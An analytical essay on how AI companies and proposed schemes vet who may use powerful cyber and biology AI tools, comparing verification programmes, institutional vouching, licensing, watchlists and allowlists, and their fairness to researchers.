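People can lose access for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as turning off the extra account security. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing access in July 2026 because the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. Support staff said they could not override the result of a later check.

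OpenAI gives institutions more responsibility when the subject is biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to show that their research fits the institution's mission. The institution confirms that it has ways to report misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

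### The approvals that vanished in August 2026

On 19 August 2026, users with Blue access began reporting that they had lost it, in a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. One had passed the checks on 11 August and another had used the service for more than a month. Several said they received no warning, and that the website invited them to start verification as if they had never applied.

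OpenAI blamed a technical issue and asked the affected users to verify again. Some who tried were told they were ineligible. One failed three times and then could not start another check. Another says support staff admitted that the loss of the original approval was OpenAI's mistake but could not restore it or change the new refusal.

The news site TechCrunch spoke to five researchers who had lost access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. SentiSense found no evidence that the removals were connected to OpenAI's decision the same week to pause some of its model training over security worries, though the timing could have made them look like a crackdown.

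OpenAI now says on its help page that it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts, and it apologises for the error. This may mean that the fault had let people through without a proper check, and that removing them was the correction. That would explain why some failed the second time, but OpenAI does not say so.

If that reading is right, the programme had given powerful hacking help to people it had not properly vetted. Otherwise, OpenAI shut out legitimate researchers and refused to let them back in. The users cannot find out which, because support staff will not discuss the checks behind a refusal. By contrast, US citizens on the No Fly List can at least ask which criterion they met.

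The forum posts do not show how common wrongful refusals are, since people who got their access back had less reason to complain. But they show that two companies can disagree about the same person. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company says Anthropic's programme accepted them instantly, while OpenAI's rejected them even though they had passed its identity check. If a single global allowlist had rejected that researcher, they would have had nowhere else to apply.

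### Letting institutions vouch for scientists

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly judge applicants themselves. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose leaving much of that work to universities, hospitals and companies that already vet their researchers. Their plan covers AI tools for biology, such as those that design new proteins. They argue that finding out who is asking is easier than judging the protein, because software mostly looks for similarities to known threats and cannot reliably tell whether a new protein is dangerous.

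A researcher would apply through their institution, which would confirm their identity, their role and the purpose of the work. The organisation running the tool would decide which institutions to trust and demand more of them for riskier tools. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused a tool could lose access for all its staff.

Vouching is the first of three tiers. In the second, software compares everything the tool generates with known pathogens and toxins. Suppose a scientist produces sequences that resemble parts of the flu virus. A reviewer can let the work continue if the scientist has said they are developing a flu vaccine, but investigates further if they have said they study mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy.

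The third tier tracks behaviour over time. One odd result may mean nothing, but repeated warnings or a gradual drift from the stated project would prompt a review. A person, not software, would decide whether to suspend a user.

The plan also includes a watchlist. Hosts would refuse anyone on the US Treasury's sanctions list or the Entity List, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. A host that removed a user for misuse would add the name to a registry that other hosts could see. Feldman and colleagues think companies could start without new legislation. That is plausible for vouching, but the shared registry would raise the same antitrust and privacy questions as any other list of banned customers.

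### A licence for every user

An earlier proposal would vet everyone who wanted to use advanced AI by requiring an "AI driver's licence". Applicants would take an online course, pass a test and show valid ID, a process that might take five to twelve hours. An international body such as ISO, which sets technical standards, would decide what the test covered. Independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would penalise companies that served people without one.

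Requiring users to pass a course on using AI responsibly might reduce accidents, but it would do little against deliberate attacks because a would-be poisoner could pass it too. Similarly, a driving test shows that someone can control a car, but not whether they would drive it into a crowd. The proposal also uses a Swiss gun permit for comparison, which is closer to what an allowlist needs because the police check whether applicants have a criminal record or show signs of being dangerous.

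A licence would still verify each user's identity, and a government could revoke it, so licensing could support a watchlist. But if ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each spent five hours getting a licence, that would take six billion hours, or about three million years of full-time work. The proposal would limit the requirement to systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. That category mostly covers uses such as hiring and medical devices, so it could miss a general chatbot that can explain how to make a pathogen.

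### Who gets shut out

Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people unaffiliated with an institution to have tools that could design a pandemic pathogen. This is fairly convincing for biology, because a design is of little use without a laboratory to make and test it. It is much less convincing for cybersecurity, where someone working alone with a laptop can find serious flaws.

They suggest that a university could sponsor independent scientists, vouching for them and taking responsibility for what they do. They add that a refusal to sponsor someone would be a useful sign of risk, but a university might refuse only because it has nothing to gain from risking its own staff's access for a stranger.

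Scientists in poorer countries face extra obstacles. Feldman and colleagues suggest federally funded research as one sign of trustworthiness, a criterion that favours American laboratories. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organisations.

The companies have tried to widen access. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its first programme for sharing Mythos, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It planned to prioritise essential infrastructure, critical open-source software and safety testers, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. It has also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and in September the company offered Daybreak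 to Ukraine's government to protect civilian systems.

These measures help most where money is the obstacle. Credits do not help a hospital in a country where the programme is unavailable. A government at war also has far more influence with an AI company than a provincial clinic does.

### Insiders

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A scientist in his position would pass almost any vetting. The institution itself can also be the danger. Biopreparat's managers would have vouched for every scientist making Soviet biological weapons.

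Monitoring is the usual reply, and it works when someone's questions don't fit their job. It works less well against someone like Ivins, who would have had reason to ask about anthrax for his job. A better reply is that such experts need AI less than beginners do. An allowlist that keeps out beginners but lets in a few such experts could still prevent much of the harm that AI adds, at least until models can provide far more knowledge than the experts have.

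### The power to choose

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has made AI companies a new centre of power, because they now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that OpenAI turns down may lose customers to one it accepts. One factor OpenAI considers is an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This may be a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours large, well-known firms and does little to identify who is dangerous.

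Vetted users also depend on a company that could become their competitor. In late October OpenAI began telling people with Blue access on personal accounts that it would use their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared they would be training a rival to their own businesses. Johnson reports that OpenAI then said users could still opt out of training, and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

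Governments can also influence who gets access. OpenAI's chief executive discussed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol with the commerce secretary two days before the company limited it to customers approved by the Trump administration, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The June order on Fable and Mythos had already shown that officials could override a company's vetting.

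Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Fouad Matin as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Any company that rations access will pick winners and losers to some extent, even unintentionally. Published criteria, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to someone outside the company would limit the damage. OpenAI currently gives people rejected by its identity check no reasons and no appeal that can change the result.

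### One virology question from three users

Suppose three people ask an AI model which mutations help bird flu spread between mammals. The first develops vaccines at a university hospital. The second is an independent scientist in Kampala who tracks outbreaks in poultry. The third wants to start a pandemic and has no criminal record.

| | Watchlist | Allowlist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine developer | Gets an answer at once | Gets an answer once approved | Gets an answer once approved |
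| Scientist in Kampala | Gets an answer at once | Refused unless she finds a sponsor | Refused unless she finds a sponsor |
| First-time attacker | Gets an answer | Refused unless he can fake or borrow an approval | Refused unless he can fake or borrow an approval |
| Coverage | Known offenders | Anyone without an approved reason | The same, plus known offenders who have one |
| Typical error | Refusing someone who resembles a listed person | Refusing someone who can't prove a good reason | Mostly the allowlist's error |
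| Main cost | Identifying every user | Reviewing every applicant | Reviewing applicants and keeping the list |
| Fairness | Requires evidence against a person | Favours people with institutions | Favours people with institutions |

For this question, the allowlist is clearly safer because the watchlist would let the attacker get an answer. But the allowlist is less fair to the scientist in Kampala, who has done nothing wrong and may be the first to notice a dangerous outbreak.

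Reviewing applications need not cost a provider much if institutions do most of the vetting. If a million people applied separately and each review took an hour, a provider would need about 500 full-time reviewers for a year. If the same people came from 10,000 institutions and each institution took five hours to assess, it would need about 25. The institutions would have to pay for vetting the individual applicants.

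Adding a watchlist makes no difference to any of these three people, but it would if the man imprisoned for making ricin got a job at an approved laboratory that had not checked his past. It would also stop someone who had lost access at one company from getting approved at another. Checking only approved applicants against the list would keep the number of false matches low.

Neither list helps the scientist in Kampala. A provider could verify her identity, answer her questions, and have a biologist review her conversations. Or it could accept a sponsor such as Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, which is better placed than a company in San Francisco to know whether she really tracks bird flu.
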